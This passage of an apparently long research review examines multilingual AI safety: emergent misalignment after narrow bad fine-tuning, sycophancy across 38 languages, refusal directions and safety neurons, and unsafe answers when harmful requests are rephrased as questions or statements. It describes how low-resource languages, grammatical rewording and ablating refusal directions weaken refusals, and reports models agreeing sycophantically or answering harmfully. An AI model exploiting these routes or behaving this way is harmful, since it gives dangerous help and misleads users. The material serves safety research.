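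Experiments on fine-tuning data offer a closer comparison with safety, although they don't involve languages. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team varied the proportion of bad examples in a set of 6,000. Malicious answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure, and the team found none below those levels.

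The change inside the model began much earlier. The researchers tracked an activity pattern they call a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on text by morally questionable characters. It rose substantially with only 5% bad data, when the score for malicious answers was still 0%. That score counts only answers above a cut-off on the grader's scale, so part of the suddenness probably comes from the scoring. A safety test that shows no problem at 1% of the data and a serious one at 0.1% may have missed a similar build-up.

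### Sycophancy in 38 languages

The safety result that looks most like a threshold is about sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They sorted the languages into three tiers: 19 with a lot of data, 14 with less, and five almost absent from the usual tuning data (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia).

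In each test, a user states an opinion or plan and asks the model to agree. One prompt describes tax evasion and asks whether taxation is basically theft. The researchers wrote an agreeing reply and a disagreeing one, and calculated the average log-probability per token that the model gave to each. If the agreeing reply scored higher, they counted the model as sycophantic on that prompt. They tested each model on 188,100 prompts covering 33 topics.

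| Model | High-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Absent from tuning (%) | Change, high to low (points) | Change, low to absent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 | +7.4 | +3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 | +16.2 | +2.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 | +9.3 | +8.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 | +24.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 | +0.8 | +12.3 |
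| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 | −1.0 | +37.3 |

Every model was more sycophantic in the absent languages than in the high-resource ones, by between 11.1 and 36.4 points. In Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, sycophancy barely changed from the high tier to the low one, then jumped in the absent languages, as if there were a threshold just above them. In Qwen, Mistral and Llama, most of the increase came between the high and low tiers. A single threshold share of training data for all six models can't explain both patterns.

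The tiers are a poor guide to how much data Sarvam-M was trained on in each language. Its developers built it for Indian languages, and 11 of the 14 low-tier languages come from South Asia, so the model specialises in most of that tier. The jump separates languages the developers worked on from languages they mostly did not. This is good evidence that targeted work helps, but it doesn't show what happens as a language's share of the training data gradually shrinks.

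The jump may also reflect a loss of understanding. Guessing would give a score of about 50%, and three of the six models score between 55% and 58% in the absent languages. The increase was also similar for neutral topics such as diet and safety-critical ones such as illegal activities. In Qwen, the gap between the high tier and the absent languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on critical ones. Shah and colleagues take this as a failure of safety training to give extra protection where it matters most, but one would also expect it if the models understood less. But guessing alone can't explain the results, because several models agreed with more than 70% of the safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

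#### Tokenizer fertility

Shah and colleagues propose tokenizer fertility as the cause. They report that higher fertility correlates strongly with more sycophancy in Mistral and Qwen, but that this correlation did not hold in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. They suggest that the tokenizers of these two models protect Indian languages by handling their scripts efficiently, and that the protection disappears in Khmer and Lao, where fertility is high again.

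They call this causal evidence, but they did not change any model's tokenizer and measure the effect. Developers who design a tokenizer for Hindi or Tamil usually also add training text and tuning examples in those languages, and any of the three could reduce sycophancy. The effect of script is also hard to separate from the effect of data. Four of the five absent languages have a script that no other language in the study uses. Assamese shares a script with Bengali, so comparing the two would be more informative than the average for the tier.

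#### Why three tiers can't locate a threshold

Three averages are too few to tell a break from a smooth trend. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope, while a line with one bend has four: the height, the slope on each side and the position of the bend. Many different bent lines fit three points perfectly, and no points are left to test them.

The distances between the tiers are also unknown, so the apparent jump could be a steady rise measured at unevenly spaced points. Suppose the average shares in Gemma 3's training data were 1% for the high tier, 0.7% for the low tier and 0.001% for the absent languages. These shares are invented, but a company that invests in Indian languages could have a similar mix. If sycophancy rose by 4.3 points with every tenfold cut in share, it would rise by 0.7 points from the high tier to the low tier and by 12.2 points from the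 low tier to the absent languages. Gemma's actual increases were 0.8 and 12.3 points.

Tiers also hide languages that belong in between, such as Belarusian, which has little text of its own but is closely related to Russian.

### An experiment that could find a threshold

None of the studies described so far measures refusals while varying one language's share of the pretraining data and keeping the safety training the same. Researchers have already carried out most parts of such an experiment separately. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) describes models with 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters, pretrained on limited Arabic with English added, and evaluates them mainly by their loss on Arabic. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers runs with different numbers of languages and measures loss and ability. It also reports that training more heavily on very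 rare languages hurt performance, because their text is noisier.

That last finding is a reason not to use a rare language. A language with plenty of clean text, such as Turkish, would be better because researchers can make it artificially scarce. They could train models on 13 different shares of Turkish between 10% and 0.001%, three for every tenfold cut, and replace the missing Turkish with English. In a run of 32 billion tokens, those shares range from 3.2 billion to 320,000 tokens of Turkish, with no repetition. Every run should use the same tokenizer, so that fertility doesn't change with the share, and the mix should contain no close relatives of Turkish.

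Every model in the Turkish experiment would then go through exactly the same safety training, so the whole fine-tuning set has to be identical in every run. Fixing only the number of refusals would still let their share of the examples change. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, kept 1,539 refusal examples and 280 helpful ones fixed while raising the share of general data from 10% to 60%, which cut the refusals' share from about 76% to 34%. One version of the Turkish fine-tuning set could contain only English refusals and another could include a fixed number in Turkish, to test whether scarce pretraining text matters less when there are safety examples in the language.

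The experiment must be repeated with different random seeds at each share, because Zhao and colleagues' results split into clusters. Ten seeds per share would mean 130 pretraining runs. Gu and colleagues needed about 256 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to train a 410-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, so 130 runs would take about 33,000 GPU-hours, which is little compared with the compute used to train a commercial model. The researchers should plot every run as well as the average, since a smooth average can hide a split between models that refuse reliably and models that hardly refuse at all.

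The outcome should be continuous. Shah and colleagues' method would work if researchers kept the difference between the two log-probabilities (the margin) instead of turning it into a yes or no. They would compare a fixed refusal with a fixed helpful reply for each harmful and harmless request. Neuwinger and colleagues' dataset has matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in 60 languages, but its human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, so the harmless half would need checking. The gap between the margins on harmful and harmless requests would be a continuous version of refusal selectivity, and it should be close to zero if the model understands neither. A separate test of Turkish comprehension would show whether understanding fails at the same share.

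Finally, the researchers would fit smooth and broken curves to the results and compare how well each predicts shares left out of the fitting. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of interacting models in 16 languages, made a simpler comparison. Its pilot data had suggested that harmful side effects of alignment rose suddenly beyond a certain level. With the full data, a line with a bend fitted no better than a straight one for either of two outcomes, by a standard score that penalises extra parameters. But the study allowed a bend at only one point, so it could have missed a break elsewhere. In the Turkish experiment, the researchers should let the position of the break vary and simulate data from the smooth curve to see how often a broken curve predicts better by chance.

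If refusals dropped suddenly at a share of Turkish where comprehension was still declining smoothly, that would be strong evidence for a safety threshold. If both dropped suddenly at the same share, the threshold would be in comprehension. Either result would need to be repeated in a second language, to show that it isn't specific to Turkish, and with a second model size. If Gu and colleagues' explanation is right, the sudden drop should come at a smaller share in the larger model.

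## Transfer: how safety learned in one language reaches others

If the fine-tuning set in the Turkish experiment contained only English refusals, the model could learn to refuse in Turkish only through *cross-lingual transfer*, in which something learned in one language carries over to another. Transfer is possible because a model processes different languages in partly the same way. Each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. After pretraining, sentences that mean the same thing in different languages tend to have similar activations. Safety training in English changes how the model responds to certain activations, and this change affects Turkish to the extent that harmful Turkish requests produce similar activations.

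A language's share of the training data could matter because a model trained on little text in that language has few examples from which to learn how the language's words relate to the concepts it uses for English. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) found that the activations for different sentences are more alike in languages with less data, which makes the sentences harder to tell apart. In many layers of the Llama and Qwen models, this similarity rose steadily as the amount of data fell, though a language's structure also affected it.

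A simplified calculation shows what should determine how much transfers. Suppose the refusal margin is w · x, where x is the list of activations for a request and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A training step on a harmful English request adds a small multiple, η, of its activations x_E to w. The margin for the same request in another language, with activations x_L, then rises by

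η × (x_E · x_L) = η × |x_E| × |x_L| × cos θ

If each list is drawn as an arrow, the bars denote the arrow's length. The last factor is the *cosine similarity* of the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the margin starts at −3 in every language, so the model refuses 5% of the time, and training raises it to +3 in English, where the model then refuses 95% of the time. If the arrows are of equal length, the margin rises by 5.4 in a language with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the model refuses 92% of the time. With a similarity of 0.4, the margin rises by only 2.4 and the refusal rate reaches 35%. Real models are far more complicated, but researchers have measured both direction and length in several ways.

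### Less toxic text in 17 languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) gave early evidence that preference training in English can reduce toxic output in many languages. The researchers trained mGPT, a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. The model then generated 25 continuations for each test prompt in 17 languages. The probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% before training to 3.9% after. In Llama 3 8B it fell less, from 64.2% to 20.1%, probably because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in their larger models.

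To find out why the training transferred, Li and colleagues used English data to look for *neurons*, single units within a layer, that promote toxic words in mGPT. They found 36 out of 196,608. These neurons were also active on toxic prompts in many other languages, and some promoted words with related meanings in several languages. Directly reducing the activity of the 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. The English preference training had also reduced their activity across languages.

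The researchers then used *sentence retrieval* to try to predict which languages would benefit most. This test compares the model's activations for a sentence in, say, Korean with its activations for a set of English sentences, and picks the English sentence whose activations are most similar. Accuracy is the share of sentences for which this is the correct translation. With 200 sentences per language, accuracy correlated with the percentage reduction in toxicity at 0.73, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation between languages.

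That is a good result for a test that takes so little compute, but it doesn't show that retrieval is better than counting data. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the fewest tokens in mGPT's pretraining, so a developer could have picked them out from the token counts alone. The automatic toxicity scorer also didn't support any of the rarest languages.

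Refusing harmful requests may be harder to transfer between languages than avoiding toxic text. A model can avoid toxic words by continuing with something bland, but to refuse, it has to recognise that a request is harmful and respond in a particular way. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found only limited transfer for refusals.

### Refusal directions

Researchers can check more directly whether refusals transfer between languages. They average a model's activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests in the same language, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a *refusal direction* if moving the activations along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse.

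In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages besides English and found that these directions were nearly parallel across languages. Adding the English direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B made it refuse almost every harmful request in most of the languages. In Yoruba, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse fell from 58% to 28%. Removing the direction reduced refusals across languages, so the direction does influence whether the model refuses.

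If the directions are nearly the same, it is puzzling that the models refuse so much less in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated in languages other than English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares how close each request is to its own group and to the other group. It is near 1 for two tight groups far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap. They gave scores for five languages:

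| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Llama, not refused (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, separation | Qwen, not refused (%) | Gemma 2 9B, separation | Gemma, not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.39 | 9.6 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 13.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 | 0.20 | 14.9 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 | 0.21 | 21.0 | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 | 0.29 | 74.0 | 0.23 | 56.6 |

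In Gemma, ranking the languages by separation gives the same order as ranking them by refusal rate. Separation predicts little in the other two models, with rank correlations of 0.1 for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen. Both separate Yoruba better than German, yet they fail to refuse about three-quarters or more of the harmful Yoruba requests. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests lie close to one another, which raises the separation score even though they are not far from the harmless ones. That may be right, but the score can still be misleading in the languages where a developer most needs a warning.

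#### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more such languages on Qwen2.5-14B. Its resource classes come from earlier work and range from 0 for the least resourced languages to 5 for the most.

| Language | Alphabet | Larger related language | Resource class | Separation | Not refused (%) |
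|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | – | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9 |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | Russian (Cyrillic) | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | Latin | none close | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5 |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | Turkish (Latin), less close | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9 |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | Persian (Arabic) | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0 |

Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, but their rates range from 25% to 92%, so the alphabet alone can't explain the differences. Relatedness to Russian fits the differences better. Belarusian shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Russian, whereas Bashkir is a Turkic language with many Russian loanwords and Tajik is an Iranian language. Tajik is related to Persian, a larger language, and speakers of the two can mostly understand each other. But Persian uses the Arabic alphabet, so the two languages have few tokens in common, which may be why Tajik seems to benefit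 little from Persian.

However, Belarusian also has more resources than the other two, so three languages in one model aren't enough to tell whether the difference comes from having a close relative or from having more data. Testing Rusyn would help, because it is closely related to Belarusian and Russian but has very little text.

Results from other models cast some doubt on whether a language benefits from being close to Russian. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test of 60 languages, Belarusian had an unsafe-answer rate of 19.2% in Olmo-3.1-32B and 14.3% in Apertus-8B, both above those models' averages for translated requests. Its rate in Llama-3.3-70B was below average, at 2.9%. Longpre and colleagues found that closely related languages help most in pretraining, but that benefit evidently doesn't always extend to refusals.

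Ivanova's figures also count every answer that isn't a refusal, including confused ones. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the requests, but only 16% of its answers were harmful. The gap could be much wider in Bashkir and Tajik if the model understands them less well, so their rates of 88% and 92% don't mean that nearly every request gets a harmful answer.

The directions were less universal than in the earlier study. In the layer where the English direction worked best, its cosine similarity to the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. The match with English was better in later layers for Bashkir and in earlier layers for Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions taken from these two languages don't reliably affect refusals in any language. Her results for Tajik are less clear-cut. The Tajik direction evidently has something in common with the Belarusian and English directions,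 because removing it raised the share of requests not refused from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English.

Adding the English direction had a large effect even in languages where the model had rarely refused. The share of requests not refused fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in all three languages, and the main problem is that harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik seldom trigger a refusal. This fits Aziz and colleagues' evidence that models often detect the harm in low-resource languages but still don't refuse.

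#### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal remains in four African languages. They compared the English direction r_E with r_L, the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the other language:

retained signal = (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E)

The result is 100% if harmful requests shift the activations along the English direction as far as they do in English. It is zero if they cause no shift in that direction, and negative if they cause a shift the opposite way. For literal translations, the results in one middle layer were as follows:

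| Language | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27%, where the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.46 to the English one and is about 59% as long (0.46 × 0.59 ≈ 0.27). Rewriting the requests to suit local culture made little difference, since the directions for literal and rewritten requests had a similarity of at least 0.95 within each language.

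The amount of web text in each language explains these results poorly. Twi probably has the least of the four, but it is the only one with a positive value in all three models, and it has the highest value in two of them.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Ivanova found that the best match with English can occur in different layers for different languages, so a value from a single layer may understate how much two languages share. Oppong and colleagues gave no values for a language such as French, which would have shown how much of the signal usually remains when refusals transfer. Amharic words split into so many tokens that tokenization alone may have distorted the results.

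As a check on behaviour, they calculated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase. The average probability was about 1%, which agrees with the weak internal signal, though this measure misses refusals that are worded unusually or written in another language.

### Shared safety neurons

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, instead identified the set of neurons for each language whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless requests. They measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. If each language has 100 such neurons and 50 are shared, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or one-third.

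High-resource languages shared more neurons with one another than low-resource languages shared with each other or with high-resource languages. Making the English neurons more active reduced harmful answers in other languages too, but by very different amounts. Liang and colleagues attribute the differences to overlap, since making an English neuron more active does little for a language that relies on other neurons.

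Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, switched off the safety neurons that a language shared with English in Qwen3-8B. This raised the average unsafe-answer rate in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4%, so the shared neurons contribute to safety.

The shared neurons are only part of the explanation, however. When the researchers switched off all the safety neurons they had found for each language, the average over all languages, including English, rose by about 26 points, compared with about nine when they switched off only the shared ones. Much of the safety behaviour therefore seems to depend on neurons outside the shared set, although the researchers conclude that other languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English.

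Zhang and colleagues also report that languages with more shared neurons have lower unsafe-answer rates. They call the correlation strong and describe overlap as a predictor of safety, but they say the relationship isn't linear and give no single coefficient. Without one, readers can't tell whether the number of shared neurons predicts safety better than the number of tokens does.

Overlap alone did not make English safety training transfer reliably. When the researchers fine-tuned only the English safety neurons on English data, the average unsafe-answer rate on one test fell from 30.2% to 7.2% in Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 7.8% to 42.9% in Gemma 2 9B. *Who Bridges Safety?* used a different training method on the same Gemma model, with high-resource languages only, and reports a rate of 1.2% on the same test. The result for the same pretrained model therefore depended heavily on the details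 of its safety training.

Safety training in several languages reduced unsafe answers even in Bengali, which the researchers left out of the safety data. Llama's unsafe-answer rate in Bengali fell from 66% to 13% on one set of requests and from 73% to 15% on another. Bengali has its own script and few close relatives with large amounts of text, so this is better evidence for a shared mechanism than transfer between Spanish and Portuguese would be.

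### The assistant persona in 31 languages

The study that found the clearest relationship to data share examined the model's assistant character rather than its refusals. A chat model can play many characters, but by default it answers as a helpful assistant. Researchers can find an *assistant axis* by taking the model's average activations when it answers normally and subtracting its average activations when it plays other roles. Refusing harmful requests is part of the assistant's usual behaviour, so a weaker or different assistant character in some languages might help explain weaker refusals there.

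Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted this axis separately in 31 languages. They gave Qwen3-32B 30 roles, such as a doctor, a soldier and an alien, and asked 50 questions in each language. They then compared three quantities with each language's share of Common Crawl, and repeated the main comparisons in two other models:

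| Rank correlation with Common Crawl share | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the axis to the English axis | 0.774 | 0.834 | 0.482 |
| Length of the axis | 0.904 | 0.835 | 0.529 |
| Position of normal answers on the English axis | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.657 |

In languages with more text, the axis points closer to the direction of the English axis. It is also longer, so normal answers differ more from role-play. The last row shows how close the model's normal answers are to the assistant end of the English axis. All three relationships are strong in Qwen and Gemma and weaker in Llama.

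Cosine similarity to English in Qwen ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The average was 0.846 in the high-resource band, 0.777 in the medium band and only 0.577 in the low one. Random variation in the method explains little of this spread, since two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two Swahili runs 0.886.

#### Ruling out other explanations

Tokenizer fertility could also explain the differences, because averaging over many small pieces of words could shorten the axis or change its direction even if the assistant character were the same. Yoo and colleagues tested this with a regression that estimated each factor's effect while holding the other constant. Common Crawl share still had a large effect on the axis's length, while fertility had no significant effect. Both had about equally large effects on its direction. On its own, fertility correlated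 more strongly with direction than share did (−0.875 against 0.774), so a developer could predict the direction at least as well from fertility as from share.

Similarity to English vocabulary did not explain the results either, as it no longer had a significant effect on direction after the researchers accounted for share. The main patterns in the model's normal answers also remained when the researchers used only the first 96 tokens of each answer.

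None of this shows that scarce text causes the differences. The mix of languages in Qwen's training data is not public, so a language's share of Common Crawl may be a proxy for its share of either the pretraining data or the later training data. The researchers also used machine translation without having native speakers check it, and poor translations are more likely in low-resource languages.

In another test, changing the model's activations along a language's own axis generally affected harmful answers slightly more than changing them along the English axis.

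#### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average similarity to the other languages was also low, at 0.509, compared with 0.785 among the others. Yet the Chinese axis was the longest of all 31, and the model's normal Chinese answers were closer to the English assistant end than those in any other non-English language.

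Qwen models refuse to answer some politically sensitive questions in Chinese, or answer them falsely. Yoo and colleagues suggest that training the models to do this may also change the assistant's broader character in Chinese. Their evidence is indirect, but this is a plausible example of later training having an effect that a language's share of web text wouldn't reveal.

On 315 harmful requests designed to be hard to refuse, Qwen gave no clearly harmful answers in Chinese, while the average over nine non-English languages was about 51%. Similarity to English would have suggested that Chinese was one of the weaker languages, so the exception matters for predicting safety. A model can evidently be safe in a language that it represents differently from English internally, if the developer has trained the model's behaviour in that language directly.

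### Internal alignment compared with data share

No study has yet shown that a measure of internal alignment predicts weak refusals better than data share does, and in the few direct comparisons possible, share predicts them better or about equally well. For the five languages with separation scores in Wang and colleagues' study, resource bands predict refusals well. English, German and Chinese are high-resource, Thai is medium and Yoruba is low, and refusals fall from each band to the next in Qwen and Gemma. The only exception is in Llama, which refuses slightly fewer Chinese requests than Thai ones. Separation scores predict refusals as well as the bands do only in Gemma.

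In Ivanova's results, separation and resource class order the languages almost equally well. Both put English, Belarusian and Yoruba in the right order, ahead of Bashkir and Tajik. Resource class doesn't distinguish between the last two, and separation puts them in the wrong order.

Such comparisons are easy with data share because the languages range from English to some with almost no text, but share is much less useful for comparing languages within the same resource band. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese but 2.3% in French, although both are high-resource languages. A measure of alignment might explain that difference, but the published separation scores cover neither language.

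Even a good measure of alignment may not predict unsafe answers, because shared representations also transfer the ability to answer. In Oppong and colleagues' study, the Llama model retained far more of the English refusal signal in Swahili than Qwen2.5 did. But in Atil and colleagues' tests of models of about the same size, Llama gave unsafe answers in Swahili far more often than Qwen2.5, which may be because it understood Swahili better. Alignment should therefore predict refusals more directly than it predicts harmful answers.

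The measures also become available at different times. A developer knows the data shares before training begins and can test sentence retrieval as soon as pretraining ends. Refusal directions and safety neurons exist only after safety training, and finding them requires translated harmful requests. By then, the developer could instead give the model those requests and count the refusals.

Sentence retrieval is therefore the most promising internal measure for forecasting, although the evidence for it concerns toxicity rather than refusals. Apertus would be a good model for testing it on refusals, because its pretraining data is public and Neuwinger and colleagues have already measured its answers in 60 languages. Researchers could predict refusal rates from each language's share of the training data alone, then from that share and retrieval accuracy together, and compare the errors on languages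 not used to fit the predictions.

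## Variety in the safety training data

Even a good forecast from pretraining data would leave out the safety training itself, which differs between developers and is far easier to change than a pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning data is also easier to count, because a fine-tuning prompt is usually short and asks for one thing. A program can therefore label the prompt's grammatical form, which it can't usefully do for a whole web page. The *variety* of a set of safety examples is how many languages, registers or grammatical forms it contains and how evenly the examples cover them.

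### Commands and other grammatical forms

Most test sets phrase harmful requests as commands. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 such requests and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms, such as a question or a statement, with the same meaning. They gave all eight versions to 16 open models, two sizes from each of eight families.

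All 16 models gave unsafe answers more often when the request was not a command, and the same form of request was the worst for every model. The unsafe-answer rate for that form was 15 points higher than for commands in Tulu-3 70B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 71 points higher in Apertus 8B. The other 14 models fell between these two. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps, and in three families the larger model had the bigger one.

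These rates are higher than those from most other studies because Klerings and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. A model that answers a request harmfully 10% of the time will fail this test 65% of the time. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap was 60 points with ten tries but 24 points with one.

The models' activations still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the grammar changes. Klerings and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful commands and over harmless ones, then classified new requests by which average their activations were closer to. Accuracy for commands was modest, at about 70% where guessing would give 50%, but it was just as high for the other forms, even though refusals fell. Similarly, Aziz and colleagues found that activations separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC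 above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages they tested.

The grammatical form of a request affects whether a model refuses it. In Gemma 2 2B, Klerings and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused all 97 harmful requests that it had previously answered and that were not phrased as commands. Strengthening random patterns led to refusal only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command pattern also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless but sensitive-sounding requests it had previously answered. The model therefore seems to have learned to refuse when a request is both harmful and phrased as a command, although harm alone should be enough.

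### Command shares in three training sets

The obvious suspect is the training data. Klerings and colleagues examined the public fine-tuning and later training sets of three model families and labelled the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. The share of commands was as follows:

| Family | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Preference training (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
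|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 87 | 81 | 84 |
| Tulu 3 | 73 | 82 | 60 |
| Apertus | 59 | 81 | – |

Commands are the majority everywhere, and 96% to 97% of the sentences are in the active voice. But these shares don't predict which models are weakest. Apertus has the lowest command share in supervised fine-tuning, and its 8B model has the largest gap of all 16 models.

A standard measure of variety makes the mismatch clearer. If *p* is the share of commands and the rest are questions, the effective number of forms is

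1 / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This score is 2 for an even split and 1 if every prompt is a command. Apertus's fine-tuning set scores 1.94, close to the maximum, while Tulu 3's scores 1.65 and Olmo 3's scores 1.29. If safety depended on variety across the whole set, Apertus should have been the safest of the three.

The amount of safety data fits the two extremes better. About 10% of Tulu 3's fine-tuning examples are safety examples, compared with at most 1.4% of Apertus's, going by their labels. This is only a guess at the reason, because it compares just two models, and one is nearly nine times as large as the other.

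Counting commands and questions in the safety examples alone isn't enough to predict the weakness either. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the two forms are more balanced in the safety examples than in the rest of the data, yet both families have the weakness. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the many commands in the ordinary data outweigh the better balance in the safety data.

### Retraining with varied safety examples

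To test whether the data causes the weakness, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B three times on a tenth of Tulu 3's fine-tuning set. One version had no safety examples. In the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data, either all as commands or in a mixture of forms. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries:

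| Safety examples | Commands (%) | Statements (%) | Worst form (%) | Average of the other five forms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 27 | 90 | 75 |
| Commands only | 0 | 5 | 85 | 48 |
| Varied forms | 23 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Varied examples cut the rate for the worst form from 85% to 8%, and the model did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Since the pretrained model was the same each time, this is strong evidence that the form of the safety examples matters.

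However, training on the varied set also raised the rate for commands from 0% to 23%, which made commands the least safe form. The highest rate for any form therefore fell from 85% to 23%, rather than to 8%. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the rate for commands rose because the varied set had fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while the ordinary examples still taught the model to obey commands. They add that the effect might be weaker with more training data.

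Which version gives fewer harmful answers overall depends on how people phrase harmful requests. If the seven other forms are equally common, the version trained only on commands does better when commands make up more than about 62% of harmful requests, and the varied version does better below that. Many real requests are probably commands, so a developer would do better to add varied examples than to replace commands with them.

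Training on commands alone explains only part of the gap between commands and the worst form. It widened the gap to 85 points, but the version without safety examples already had a gap of 52 points, with rates ranging from 27% to 90%. That initial gap must come from the pretrained model or from the other 99% of the fine-tuning data.

The result also does not fit well with Klerings and colleagues' explanation for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. In the retraining experiment, varied safety examples overcame ordinary data that was still mostly commands, even though they were only 1% of the total. If that is enough, the balanced safety data in the two released families should have worked too. One possible reason it did not is that "balanced" there refers only to commands and questions. The count did not include the other forms in the test, so balanced data could lack all of them.

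This experiment can't show whether variety helps with forms that are missing from the safety data, because the same language model rewrote the training examples and the test requests into the same set of forms. Another kind of variety, training on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, reduced the gap in Gemma 2 9B only from 25 to 19 points.

### Task forms missing from safety training

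In an older experiment, reported in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) left forms out on purpose. They trained models of about 3 million parameters on an artificial language that they had built and fully controlled.

Each input consists of two task symbols followed by a string of 15 to 25 text symbols. Each task symbol stands for a fixed rule that replaces every text symbol with another, and the model has to write out the result. Whether an input counts as safe depends on the combination of task and text, just as a request to design something could be harmless for a bicycle but dangerous for a bomb. In safety training, the model learned to carry out the tasks in safe inputs as usual and to answer unsafe inputs with a special "null" symbol, which stands for a refusal.

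Jain and colleagues left two of the 12 task symbols out of safety training. Each of the two stood for the same rule as one of the other ten. An unsafe input with a missing symbol is therefore like a harmful request, in a language without safety examples, to a model that has learned to refuse the same request in English.

The table shows how accurately the models carried out unsafe tasks after three kinds of safety training, so lower is safer:

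| Safety training | Familiar task symbols (%) | One missing task symbol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 51.6 | 100 |
| Preference training | 11.8 | 96.1 |
| Imitating good answers and unlearning bad ones | 5.0 | 98.5 |

(The models also produced the null symbol for at least 99.6% of familiar unsafe inputs. That figure and the first column add up to more than 100%, so they evidently come from different test conditions.)

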